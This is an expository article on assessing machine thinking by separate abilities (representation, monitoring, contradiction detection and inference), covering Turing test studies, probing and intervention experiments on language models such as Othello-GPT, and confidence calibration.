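# Assessing machine thinking by its component abilities: representation, monitoring, contradiction detection and inference

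## Replacing “is it human?” with a list of abilities

In assessment by component abilities, an assessor tests a machine separately for each of the abilities that make up thinking and reports how far the machine has each one. This is an alternative to the better-known question of whether a machine can pass for a human. A short list might contain four abilities. Representation means having an inner state that carries information about something and can be wrong, and using that state because of the information it carries. Monitoring means tracking one's own knowledge, confidence and errors, which psychologists count as part of metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking). Contradiction detection means noticing that a set of statements or beliefs cannot all be true. Inference means reaching a new conclusion because what the system already represents supports it.

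The approach comes from the philosophy of mind. It became a practical matter once large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, began to pass for human in controlled experiments while people still disagreed about whether the models think.

### The imitation game

Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, started from the question “Can machines think?” and dropped it within a page. He wrote that answering it from the ordinary meanings of the words would lead to an opinion poll, which he thought absurd. He replaced it with a game in which an interrogator sends typed questions to a man and a woman, both out of sight, and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Later in the paper, a man takes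 the woman's place. People now call this version, in which a judge has to tell the human from the machine, the Turing test.

The typed format prevented the interrogator from judging the players by looks or voice, and it allowed questions on almost any subject. Turing's sample questions ask for a sonnet, a chess move and a sum. The witness takes about thirty seconds to answer the sum and is wrong by a hundred. Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning.

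The game has two faults as a test of thinking. A machine might pass because it imitates people well, whatever else it can do, and a machine that thinks very differently from us might fail. Turing recognized the second fault. He pointed out that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away at once by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic, and that machines might likewise do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a man does. He called this objection “a very strong one”, but replied that nobody need worry about it if a machine does play the game well. That is true, but it covers only machines that pass. An assessor can conclude nothing from the game about a machine that fails.

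### What the pass rates show

The danger that a machine would pass by imitation stayed largely hypothetical for decades. Even with older language models, judges in three-party tests identified the machine more than 90% of the time. That changed with the experiments in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), whose first results circulated in 2025. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator chatted with a human and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose the one that seemed human.

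Some of the language models received only a minimal prompt (the instructions a model gets before a conversation), which stated that they were in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received a persona: a young, rather introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. As a baseline, the researchers included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple hand-written rules. They later ran a second version with fifteen-minute games, in which GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had withdrawn the older model. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human. Guessing would produce 50%.

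| System | Instructions | 5-minute games | 15-minute games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | persona | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 | persona | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | minimal | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 | minimal | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | fixed rules | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | minimal | 21% | – |

ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s, was included to check that the interrogators were paying attention. If they had been guessing, they would have chosen it as the human about half the time. They chose it in 23% of the short games, so they could tell a weak imitator from a person, which makes the 73% for GPT-4.5 hard to dismiss as noise. Still, some interrogators who chose ELIZA over a real person said it had been too rude or too sarcastic to be an AI.

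The persona roughly doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, but it presumably did not change what the model could work out, since the underlying model was the same in both conditions. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The reason they gave most often for a verdict was linguistic style, and one of the better clues that a witness was human was that the witness did not know something. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen explains that the models won because they made mistakes as a human would. Jones and Bergen do not think simple tricks can fully explain the result, since a machine that passes has to seem more human than half of the real people it is compared with. That is a fair point, and it shows that the models have a considerable skill. The researchers describe that skill as humanlikeness, or more exactly as a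 fit with what interrogators expect of people, and they doubt that it is a direct measure of intelligence.

A later experiment supports the same conclusion. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish, because Finnish makes up much less of the text that models learn from and its colloquial form differs markedly from its formal one. They had ChatGPT 5.2 write its own role instructions and ran 36 games. The judges' final verdicts were right in 47% of games, wrong in 44% and undecided in 8%. Judges who relied on linguistic cues were wrong more often than right, usually because they took colloquial Finnish for a sign of a human author. With only 36 games, the experiment could have missed a modest edge for the judges, so it is weaker evidence than the American study. People still do well in other settings. In the group chats of *Book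 your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), they told humans from language models with 72% accuracy. In the speech experiments of *Human or Machine?* (2026), judges took the best system in English for human 38% of the time, compared with 87% for real human speakers. Each study tested different systems, so these figures can't be used as a ranking, but the outcome plainly depends a good deal on the channel and on what the judges look for.

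### Human-like and human-level

The question of whether a machine is "as good as a human" combines two comparisons, which *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) separates. A human-level system matches or exceeds human accuracy on a task, while a human-like system responds as people do, with similar mistakes, similar uncertainty and a similar spread of answers across a population. A pocket calculator is far above human level at long division but not at all human-like. A program could also be human-like but of little use, for example if it forgot to carry the one about as often as a schoolchild does.

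Data also show that behaving like a person differs from doing well on standard tests of AI. Ying and colleagues gave 117 people questions from nine well-known benchmarks (standard sets of test questions with an official answer key). On average, participants agreed with the key 69.7% of the time. On a benchmark about whether remarks are supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss, so a model with a perfect score would behave quite unlike people. In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues (2022) ran 25,650 Turing-like tests on tasks such as captioning images and holding a conversation. They found that success at imitation correlated only minimally with standard measures of AI performance. When judges read finished conversations, ChatGPT 3.5 was a slightly worse imitator than the chatbot Blenderbot. Judges labelled Blenderbot human in 67%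 of its conversations with other machines, and labelled people talking to people human 64% of the time.

An assessor can ask whether a machine notices contradictions without comparing it to humans, because the ability isn't defined in terms of humans. Human scores may still be a convenient way to measure how well the machine does it.

### From disabilities to design requirements

Lists of abilities entered the debate as lists of things machines supposedly could not do. Under the heading “various disabilities”, Turing collected claims that machines would never be kind or friendly, have a sense of humour, tell right from wrong, make mistakes, fall in love, enjoy strawberries and cream, learn from experience, use words properly, think about themselves, or do anything really new.

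Turing replied that hardly anyone offers support for such claims. People have seen thousands of machines that were ugly, limited and built for one purpose, and they conclude that all machines must be so. He thought this a poor induction from a small sample, and he attributed many of the limits to the tiny storage capacity of the machines of the time. He also answered several of the items individually, and two of those answers still matter. The first concerns mistakes. He separated errors of functioning, where a part breaks or sticks, from errors of conclusion, where a machine in good order produces a false statement. Errors of conclusion are possible only once someone attaches a meaning to the machine's output, and a machine that draws general conclusions from experience is bound to get some of them wrong. The second concerns self-directed thought. He argued that a machine can be its own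 subject matter in the plain sense that it can predict the effect of changes to its own structure, or observe the results of its behaviour and alter its programs to do better. These answers contain early versions of two component abilities, representation that can be wrong and monitoring.

The list of disabilities is a jumble, though. Enjoying strawberries appears next to using words properly, and the list gives no criteria for having any of these abilities. In 1985 the philosopher Aaron Sloman proposed a more orderly approach in *What Enables a Machine to Understand?* He held that the everyday word “understanding” covers a complex cluster of capabilities, and that different people, animals and machines may have different subsets of it. He thought that asking which capabilities are necessary for *real* understanding treats an ordinary word as more precise than it is. He suggested asking instead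 which design requirements for understanding a given machine meets.

Sloman's list has thirteen conditions for saying that a system uses symbols to refer to a world. For example, the system builds complex symbols from simple ones by rules, and the meaning of a complex symbol depends on its parts and their arrangement. It associates symbols with objects, properties and actions. It can examine its world and tell which formulas are true of it. It can derive new symbols from old ones in ways that preserve truth. It can detect errors in what it has stored, for instance by finding that two descriptions are inconsistent and working out which to reject. It can use symbols to form goals and to plan. Sloman asked how a machine might satisfy each condition. Ordinary computers of the time already met several in a simple form, even without an AI program, because their symbols for memory locations and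 numbers make them act on those locations and count with those numbers. A filing cabinet also holds information but meets none of the conditions. Sloman also thought that what people understand matters to them, and that no existing machine had desires of its own that would make information matter to it.

The word “design” matters because Sloman did not trust behaviour alone. A programmer with extraordinary foresight could prepare a huge table of answers to every question in a test, much like the lookup-table machine that the philosopher Ned Block had described a few years earlier. A machine using the table would pass the test but fail on the first question the programmer had not foreseen.

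### Capacities and their parts

Sloman's complaint about the table depends on the difference between a capacity, or ability, which is what a system can do under suitable conditions, and a performance, which is what it does on one occasion. Crediting a system with a capacity therefore means making many claims about untested cases, such as that it would still have coped if someone had changed the numbers or reworded the question. A performance can overstate a capacity, as a lucky guess does, but it can also understate one. Ying and colleagues cite Chaz Firestone's argument that a machine may do badly in a comparison with people because researchers administered the task differently to each, and Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank's finding that a task's side demands can hide what a language model can do.

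In the persona experiment, GPT-4.5 passed for human in 36% of games with minimal instructions. An assessor who stopped there would have concluded that it could not pass, but it could with the right instructions. UC San Diego reports Bergen as saying that the models can appear human-like but may be less able to figure out what it would take to appear so. The single score had combined these two abilities. If "suitable conditions" may include any amount of help, however, a defender can explain away every failure, and in the extreme case the instructions contain the answer. An assessor therefore has to say beforehand which conditions count as suitable and make sure the help does not supply the ability being tested.

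In “Functional Analysis” (1975), the philosopher Robert Cummins described how to explain a complex capacity by breaking it down into simpler ones and showing how exercising them in an organised way amounts to exercising the complex one. His example is a factory's assembly line, which can make a finished product because each station performs one small task and the line combines the tasks in the right order. According to Cummins, an analysis explains more if the parts are much less sophisticated than the whole, if they differ from it in kind, and if more of the complex capacity comes from how they are organised. Splitting thinking into “thinking about trains” and “thinking about everything else” would do badly by all three measures.

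Turing had already described calculation in roughly this way. He explained that a digital computer has a store for information, a unit that carries out single operations, and a control that makes sure the instructions are followed in the right order. In some machines the single operations are as simple as “Write down 0”. Such a machine can multiply two ten-digit numbers even though none of its parts has to be able to do so alone.

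Explaining a mind by its parts raises an old worry. An explanation that includes a part that detects contradictions may seem to put a little thinker inside the big one, whose thinking must then be explained the same way, without end. Daniel Dennett replied in *Brainstorms* (1978) that these little thinkers, or homunculi, are a problem only if they have all the talents they are meant to explain. If each is less capable than the whole, and is itself made up of a team of even less capable ones, the series ends with members so simple that a mechanism can replace them. William Lycan developed the idea in *Consciousness* (1987), stressing that nature has many levels of organisation. A component at one level, such as a neuron in the brain, is a complicated system at the next level down, where biochemists study it. On this view, there is no single level that separates mind from machinery.

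The Dennett–Lycan reply shows that the regress can end, but not that any particular analysis is correct. A box marked “contradiction detector” explains nothing until someone says which simpler operations do the detecting. The reply does account for a reaction that annoyed Turing. He observed that when someone describes how a machine might do one of the supposedly impossible things, critics are unimpressed because they find any mechanical method “rather base”. If Dennett and Lycan are right, a successful explanation of human thinking would also end in simple mechanical parts.

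### Definition or profile

People can use a list of abilities in two ways, which are easy to confuse. Someone who offers the list as a definition claims that a system thinks if and only if it has every ability on the list. One good counterexample would refute that claim. People hold contradictory beliefs for years without noticing, and nobody concludes that they do not think, so anyone defending the definition has to say how much contradiction detection is enough, and any threshold will look arbitrary. A critic can also describe a system that has every ability on the list but lacks something else that seems essential, such as desires of its own or conscious experience.

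When the list is used as a profile, each ability gets a separate score and there is no overall verdict. Sloman meant his conditions to be used this way, and later researchers who published longer lists have often had profiles in mind. Current supporters of the approach include José Hernández-Orallo, Katherine Collins and colleagues. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary from CHIA, a research centre at Cambridge, describes their article in *Science*. They want evaluators to stop asking whether a system can imitate, match or replace a human, and to ask, among other things, whether its strengths and weaknesses suit a particular role. A system that draws inferences well but monitors itself badly might make a good assistant to an expert who checks its work and a poor adviser to someone who cannot.

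A profile of abilities also eases the dispute over whether language models think. *Large Language Models and the Turing Test* (Rapaport, 2025) presents this dispute as three claims that cannot all be true: whatever passes the Turing test can think; current language models pass it; and current language models do not think. Rapaport holds that what intelligence really is matters less than whether people consider a system intelligent. An assessor with a list of abilities can instead drop the first claim, accept the pass rates, and replace the third claim with findings about what the models can and cannot do.

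However, a profile will not satisfy anyone who needs a yes or no answer, such as someone who wonders whether it would be wrong to switch a machine off. Sloman wrote that even after researchers have described in detail how a machine resembles a person and how it differs, people will still want to know whether it *really* thinks or feels pain. He took that remaining question to be an ethical one, which calls for a decision about how to treat the machine.

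### A train that arrives too late

A small example shows the four abilities working together. Suppose someone tells a system that a train leaves at 9:00, takes exactly 90 minutes to reach its destination, and arrives at 11:00.

The system first has to represent the times in a form it can use. Correctly answering whether a passenger who reaches the platform at 9:05 has missed the train is some evidence that it does. It then has to infer the unstated arrival time of 10:30 and detect that this clashes with 11:00. No two of the three statements conflict, so a system that only compared them in pairs would miss the contradiction. Finally, it has to register that it lacks the information to identify the false statement. The clash would disappear if the train left at 9:30, took two hours or arrived at 10:30, and nothing in the report favours one correction over the others. This last step is monitoring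 because it concerns the limits of the system's own knowledge, not just the train.

Different failures produce different answers. If someone asks when the train arrives, a system can answer "11:00" by repeating what it heard. The answer "10:30" suggests that it inferred the time but either missed the contradiction or did not mention it. A system that calls the arrival time a misprint has detected the contradiction but claimed knowledge it does not have. The best reply is that the figures conflict and that the report alone does not show which is wrong.

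One such reply doesn't show whether the system has the ability. The system may have seen the puzzle before, and a system that answered "11:00" may have noticed the problem but answered only what was asked. The assessor could ask whether anything is wrong, but noticing the problem unprompted is half of the task. It is better to change the numbers and mix in reports where the train does arrive at 10:30, to catch a system that objects to every timetable. The assessor can then add that the station log confirms both clock times. A system that understands the case well should conclude that the journey does not take 90 minutes.

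Or it might question whether the three statements contradict each other. They do only if both clock times belong to the same time zone, which nobody has said. Clocks in Pakistan run half an hour behind those in India, so a train that left Pakistan at 9:00 and took exactly 90 minutes would reach India at 11:00 local time. Whether a system can notice this depends on whether it represented “9:00” as a bare number or as the time at a particular place.

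## Representation: having something in mind that can be right or wrong

Whether a system represents "9:00" as a bare number or as a time at a particular place depends on what goes on inside it, and its printed answer may not show which. A photocopier can also produce "9:00". Philosophers who try to say what the photocopier lacks often arrive at some version of the three conditions in the definition of representation: information, use of that information, and the possibility of error.

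It is hard to explain how a state that carries information can be wrong. In the strict sense of "indicate" that the philosopher Fred Dretske used, smoke indicates fire only if there is never smoke without fire. An indicator of this kind can't be false, because smoke does not indicate fire where it comes from a smoke machine. Dretske's solution was that a state can have the function of indicating something and fail to perform it. *Dretske on naturalizing the mind*, a summary of his later work, gives the example of a state that is supposed to indicate that it is dark, and so has the content "it's dark". Presumably the state keeps that content, and is false, when someone covers the animal's eyes at noon.

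Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) allows more kinds of information. Inner states may correlate with things in the world or correspond to them as a map does to a town, but they must interact in processes that help the system perform some task. Natural selection, learning or a similar process must have stabilised that task. A language model learns, so it is at least a candidate for having representations.

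William Ramsey's *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) objects that much of cognitive science uses "representation" to mean little more than an inner state with causes and effects. He compares this to Copernicus, who kept the solid spheres that had carried the stars in the old astronomy, although they were no longer needed once the Earth turned. Ramsey's "job description challenge" is to say what a state does in a system that makes it a representation and not just a link in a causal chain. One popular answer, as Akagi explains in *Representation Re-construed* (2018), is that a state represents whatever regularly and reliably causes it. By that standard, a Venus flytrap represents its prey, and Ramsey thinks the standard is far too generous.

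### Tree rings, a thermostat and a map

Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but the tree doesn't use it. The rings also can't be wrong. If a tree fails to grow a ring in a severe drought, the forester who counts the rings is the one who gets the age wrong.

An old-fashioned thermostat does better. It contains a strip of two metals that bends as the room cools, until it closes a switch and turns on the heating. The bend carries information about the temperature, the designer put the strip there for that reason, and anyone can make it wrong by holding a match beneath it, so the thermostat meets all three conditions. Many people find this absurd. Ramsey's challenge explains some of their discomfort, since the strip is a switch with a single effect and an engineer can describe it completely without saying that it stands for anything. Ward (2026) proposes a stricter rule: a state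 that directs behaviour is a representation only if it can be separated from particular behaviours. The strip would fail a rule like that. A digital thermostat that stores the temperature, and uses the stored number to run the heating, draw a graph and warn of frost, comes closer to passing.

A street map meets the conditions when somebody is using it. It corresponds to the streets, the walker relies on it because of that correspondence, and it is wrong if a bridge has closed. It also helps with journeys the mapmaker never thought of. A map left in a drawer doesn't meet the conditions, because nobody is using it to find their way. Similarly, if a machine has an inner map, other parts of the machine have to use it.

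An assessor who learns only that a system represents something has learned very little, because a thermostat does too. It is more useful to know what the system represents, how accurately it does so, and how many of its tasks use that representation.

### Reading a network's inner states

Jacqueline Harding turns the three conditions into tests for language models in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023). She asks what a model represents about its input while it performs a task. She leaves aside whether the model's words refer to anything outside the text, a worry related to John Searle's Chinese Room argument.

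A language model converts each word of its input into a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises the list at each of a series of layers. To test whether the activations carry information about a noun being singular or plural, a researcher runs many sentences through the model, records the activations at one layer, and labels each sentence with the right answer. The researcher then trains a second, much smaller program, called a probe, to predict the label from the activations alone. If the probe also predicts well for sentences that were not in its training set, the activations carry the information.

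The reasoning can be made exact. If Z is the property and h the activations, the information that h carries about Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. The probe's expected cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probe gives less probability to the right label, cannot be lower than H(Z | h). A low penalty therefore guarantees that little uncertainty remains.

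Finding information in a model's activations with a probe does not guarantee that the model uses it. A powerful probe may also compute the answer itself from pieces of information that the model never combines.

Harding tests whether a model uses information about a property by altering its activations so that probes become less certain about that property, while leaving other information unchanged. The output should then get worse in the expected way. If a model continuing "the man with the children" loses information about number, its choice between "is" and "are" should become less certain. If it switches to "was" instead, the intervention has damaged something else. To test for misrepresentation, she corrects the activations and checks whether the output improves. In her hypothetical example, a model wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. If it does so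 because it represents "waltzes" as a verb, moving the activations towards "noun" should make it more likely to accept the sentence.

Experiments can only approximate these tests. Harding requires an intervention to work on every plausible probe, because nobody knows how the later layers read the activations, but nobody can train all of those probes. The survey *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) lists other common assumptions, such as that a concept corresponds to a single direction in activation space, or that it sits in one layer. It also points out that a concept may have more than one representation, so a researcher could erase one, see no effect, and wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the concept.

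*Representation in large language models* (2025) disputes two parts of Harding's scheme. It rejects the idea that a state represents something only relative to a task, because explanations would then lose generality. It also drops the misrepresentation condition, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can still support reliable success. Sailors, for example, have navigated well by picturing the stars on a sphere around the Earth. This is a good reason not to rely on failures as the sign of error, but the sailors' picture still meets the condition, which requires only that a state can be wrong.

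### The Othello experiments

The best-known use of these methods involves the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between two of the player's own. Trapped discs change colour, so the state of a square can depend on much of the game so far. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received each game only as a list of squares, without the rules or a picture of the board, and had to predict the next square.

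After training, the model's top choice was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. Memorization could not explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers trained the model without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. At the best layer, a probe that was itself a small neural network got 1.7% of squares wrong. The same kind of probe got about 25% wrong on an untrained copy of Othello-GPT, while always guessing "empty" would have got 47% wrong. The untrained network almost never picks a legal move, but the moves fed into it leave traces that let a probe recover a fair amount of information about the board, so decoding alone is weak evidence.

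Li and colleagues got stronger evidence by intervening on the model's activations. They altered the activations until the probe's output showed that one square had changed, for example from white to black. They then let the model finish its computation and compared its top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, the model wrongly included or left out an average of 0.12 moves, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. In another 1,000 cases, the altered board could never arise in legal play, and the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59. These impossible boards are the best evidence in the study, because none of the model's training games contained them.

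A simpler probe, which could only add up weighted activations, had got more than 20% of the squares wrong. It had been trained to classify discs by colour, but Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that Othello-GPT represents discs by whether they belong to the player about to move. When they trained the same kind of probe to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", it reached 99.6% accuracy. They could also flip a disc in the model's representation of the board by adding a single direction to the activations at each layer, which resulted in 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the change. A failed probe therefore shows only that the information is not there in the form the researcher tested for.

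From about halfway through the game, however, the model often identified the legal moves correctly in an earlier layer than the one where a probe could first read the whole board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that there are simpler ways to find a legal move as the board fills up. Interventions on the model's representation of the board still worked in these positions, with 0.11 errors on average, so the model seems to use both the board and the simpler methods.

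### Good predictions from a poor map

A program can predict well without any information about the situation it is in. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) give the extreme example of a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until all are full. A program that picks columns at random has no information about the board, yet its choice is legal in more than 99% of positions.

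They therefore proposed two stricter tests. The compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same situation and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes sequences that lead to different situations and checks whether the model correctly identifies which continuations are possible in one but not in the other. The main trial used driving directions for Manhattan, which had 4,580 intersections in their data. One model was trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes on maps with slightly altered street lengths, to imitate traffic, and a third on random wandering. All three almost always produced a legal next turn. To simulate detours, the researchers gave each turn a 10% chance of being replaced with a random legal one.

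| Training routes | Location a probe could read | Compression (1 is perfect) | Distinction, recall (1 is perfect) | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% |
| Random | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% |

The model trained on shortest routes did very well by the usual measures, finding the true shortest route 97% of the time for pairs of places it had not met together in training. But even a 1% chance of a detour at each turn reduced its share of valid routes to 69%. The researchers also drew the map implied by the directions of the model trained on random wandering, and found streets that ran in impossible directions or would have needed flyovers. When they added random errors to correct directions at the same rate as the model's own errors, the resulting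 map was much closer to the real one, so occasional errors did not fully explain the flaws in the model's map.

The random-wandering model nevertheless handled detours almost perfectly, which suggests that a compression score of 0.50 can look worse than it is. The scores also depend on a threshold, because the researchers counted a continuation as allowed if the model gave every turn in it a probability above 1%. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) avoids such thresholds by testing models with adversarial sequences, chosen to make them fail. It raises the same concern that a probe may wrongly suggest a sound model of the world.

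Vafa and colleagues also ran their tests on Othello. A model trained on random games did well on both tests, while one trained on championship games did badly, although the older tests had shown little difference between them. In both Manhattan and Othello, models learned more about the structure from aimless examples than from expert ones, probably because experts leave most of the possibilities unexplored.

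A representation should also help its owner learn new things about what it represents. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this with planetary motion in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a model on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary motion until its predictions of position had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it a little further to give the force on each planet, which Newton's law makes proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. When they searched for the formula that best described the model's answers, they got a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples. One was the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass, and left out distance. The same search recovered Newton's law every time from a comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities, so the test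 was fair.

In the same study, Othello models further trained to output the board often produced a wrong board that still had the right set of legal moves, so they had kept enough information about the board to continue playing. The researchers also set new tasks whose answers depended only on the board. A transformer (the same type of network as Othello-GPT) trained on Othello scored 0.70 out of 1 for treating alike different sequences of moves that led to the same board, while one with no Othello training scored 0.71.

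These findings are compatible with the earlier interventions, which showed that the board inside Othello-GPT controls its choice of moves. A representation can do one job well without guiding what a model learns next. In that respect, Othello-GPT's board is more like the thermostat's strip than the street map. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) argues more favourably that models trained on the game learn its structure and do not merely memorise patterns. The experiment with the missing opening is evidence against pure memorisation, but the models could be using a collection of shortcuts that usually yields legal moves, rather than keeping a full board. All these networks were small and learned from one kind of sequence, so their failures are poor evidence about what the largest language models represent.

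### What a belief needs

A model can track a square on a board without holding any statement to be true. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) look for something more specific, an internal representation that marks sentences as true or false, or as more or less likely, and that the model uses to decide what to write. Economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but a language model can't collect winnings, so Herrmann and Levinstein propose examining its internal representations instead. They set four requirements, each of which a model can meet to varying degrees.

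Accuracy requires the tags to be mostly right on easy, settled questions where the model ought to know the answer, so a system can meet the requirement and still have false beliefs about other things. Someone interpreting an unknown language also has to begin by assuming that its speakers are right about whether it is raining. However, accuracy is not enough. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained probes that seemed to read a model's beliefs with high accuracy. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts dropped from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, which is close to chance. The probes had detected something that correlated with truth in the original sentences. Other such properties are harder to rule out. For example, "true and easy to check online" will coincide with "true" on almost any usable set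 of questions.

Coherence requires the tags to be consistent, so that a sentence and its negation are not both tagged true. Uniformity requires the same method of reading the tags to work across subjects, such as cities and plants. The evidence on uniformity is somewhat unfavourable. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false statements about cities could differ between positive and negative wording. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that uniformity is partly for the researchers' convenience. A model might track truth in a piecemeal way that nobody has yet learned to read, and better probes could reveal an order that current ones miss.

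Use requires the tags to guide what the model writes. Suppose a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella and not a newspaper. If researchers push its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, and it then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence the belief was guiding the advice. Tests like this are harder to design than the Othello tests, where the rules fix what should happen. The effect of changing a belief depends on what the model is trying to do, which researchers may not know, because true beliefs are as useful for lying as for giving honest advice.

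### Whether causes and statistics would do

Every number in a network is calculated from earlier numbers. Someone with a complete account of these calculations could predict every output without mentioning boards, streets or truth, so it is unclear what the idea of representation adds. The philosopher Frances Egan has raised a version of this objection against Shea. She argues that even on his own account, the content of a state is not needed to explain behaviour and is only a useful guide for researchers. Shea has published a reply to her and two other critics.

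One way to answer the objection is to change the information a state carries without changing what the state does. *A role for representations in inflexible behavior* recommends doing this with animal senses, including those that trigger only a single response. Suppose someone moves the thermostat from the bedroom to the kitchen but leaves it connected to the bedroom heater. The strip still bends in cold air, closing the switch and turning on the heater, but the bedroom is now often too cold because the strip carries information about the wrong room. An explanation that mentions only the strip, the switch and the heater leaves this out. A critic can add the air in both rooms to the causal explanation. But to explain why the heating used to work, the critic has to say that the strip varied with the bedroom's temperature and that the heater depended on the strip for that reason, which restates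 the claim about representation.

The Othello interventions support the same reply. Li and colleagues could predict which moves the altered model should make because they read its activations as a board and applied the rules of the game. Counting moves in the training games would have helped them little with boards that can't occur in a game. Egan could accept all this and still say that "board" is only the researchers' description. An assessor who wants to predict what a system will do in untested cases can leave that dispute open.

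Herrmann and Levinstein answer a simpler objection, that a language model cannot represent what is true because it only predicts the next word. They say that people who argue this confuse what training rewards with how the system earns the reward. Evolution rewarded reproduction, yet people keep track of the truth in many matters.

Ramsey's complaint is harder to dismiss, since if every inner cause counted as a representation, nobody could ever be wrong in saying that a system had one. The tests described here can show that such a claim is wrong. A program that finds the shortest route across Manhattan 97% of the time usually failed to find its way once one turn in ten was chosen for it. This counts against the claim that the program has a street map inside it, which implies that it could find its way after a detour.

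## Monitoring: keeping track of what one knows and where one errs

A machine's internal street map represents the streets. To use the map well, the machine also needs monitoring, which gives it some idea of how far to trust the map. For example, monitoring might tell it that it knows the centre of town but is guessing about the suburbs.

Psychologists usually describe monitoring with the framework that Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens set out in *Metamemory* (1990), which divides thinking into two levels. When a student memorises French vocabulary, the memorising happens at the object level, while the meta level keeps a simplified model of how it is going. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta level, such as the student's sense of not having learned the word for "grapefruit". Control is the flow from the meta level to the object level, as when the student studies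 that word again or decides to stop. A student can notice that a word is not yet learned and still not study it, so poor behaviour may come from poor control even when the monitoring is good.

The meta-level model can also be wrong. Someone who has read a list twice may feel sure they know it because the words look familiar, then fail a test on it the next morning.

People also know things about their own minds that they did not learn by monitoring. Someone who has read that eyewitnesses are often overconfident may conclude that they would probably be overconfident too. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) separate this "metacognitive knowledge" from monitoring and control, and note that it could be a special case of knowledge about the world. The distinction matters for language models because they learn from text that includes many descriptions of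 language models. When a chatbot warns that it may be wrong about recent events, it may only be repeating such a description. If so, it will give the same warning even when it can answer the question correctly.

### Calibration and discrimination

An assessor can test monitoring by asking a system how confident it is in each answer. Suppose systems A and B each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. A reports 70% confidence every time, while B uses two confidence levels.

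| System and confidence | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A, 70% | 70 | 30 |
| B, 90% | 60 | 7 |
| B, 30% | 10 | 23 |

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. A is perfectly calibrated. B nearly is, since it was right on 89.6% of the answers it gave with 90% confidence and 30.3% of those it gave with 30%. A common summary is the expected calibration error. As zxsimon describes in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, it is computed by sorting the answers into bins by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. With each bin weighted by its size, the error is 0 for A and 0.4 percentage points for B.

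The two systems differ greatly in discrimination, which means giving higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. To measure it, pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random and check which has the higher confidence. Each system has 70 × 30 = 2,100 such pairs. For A they are all ties, and counting a tie as half gives a score of 0.5, the same as tossing a coin. For B, the right answer has the higher confidence in 60 × 23 = 1,380 pairs. The two are level in 60 × 7 + 10 × 23 = 650 pairs, and the wrong answer is ahead in the remaining 70. The score is therefore

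(1,380 + 650/2) / 2,100 ≈ 0.81.

Someone with time to check 33 answers would find 23 of B's 30 mistakes by checking the answers B was unsure of. With A, they could only choose answers at random and would find about ten mistakes. A may not be monitoring anything, since it could simply have learned that it usually gets 70% of such questions right.

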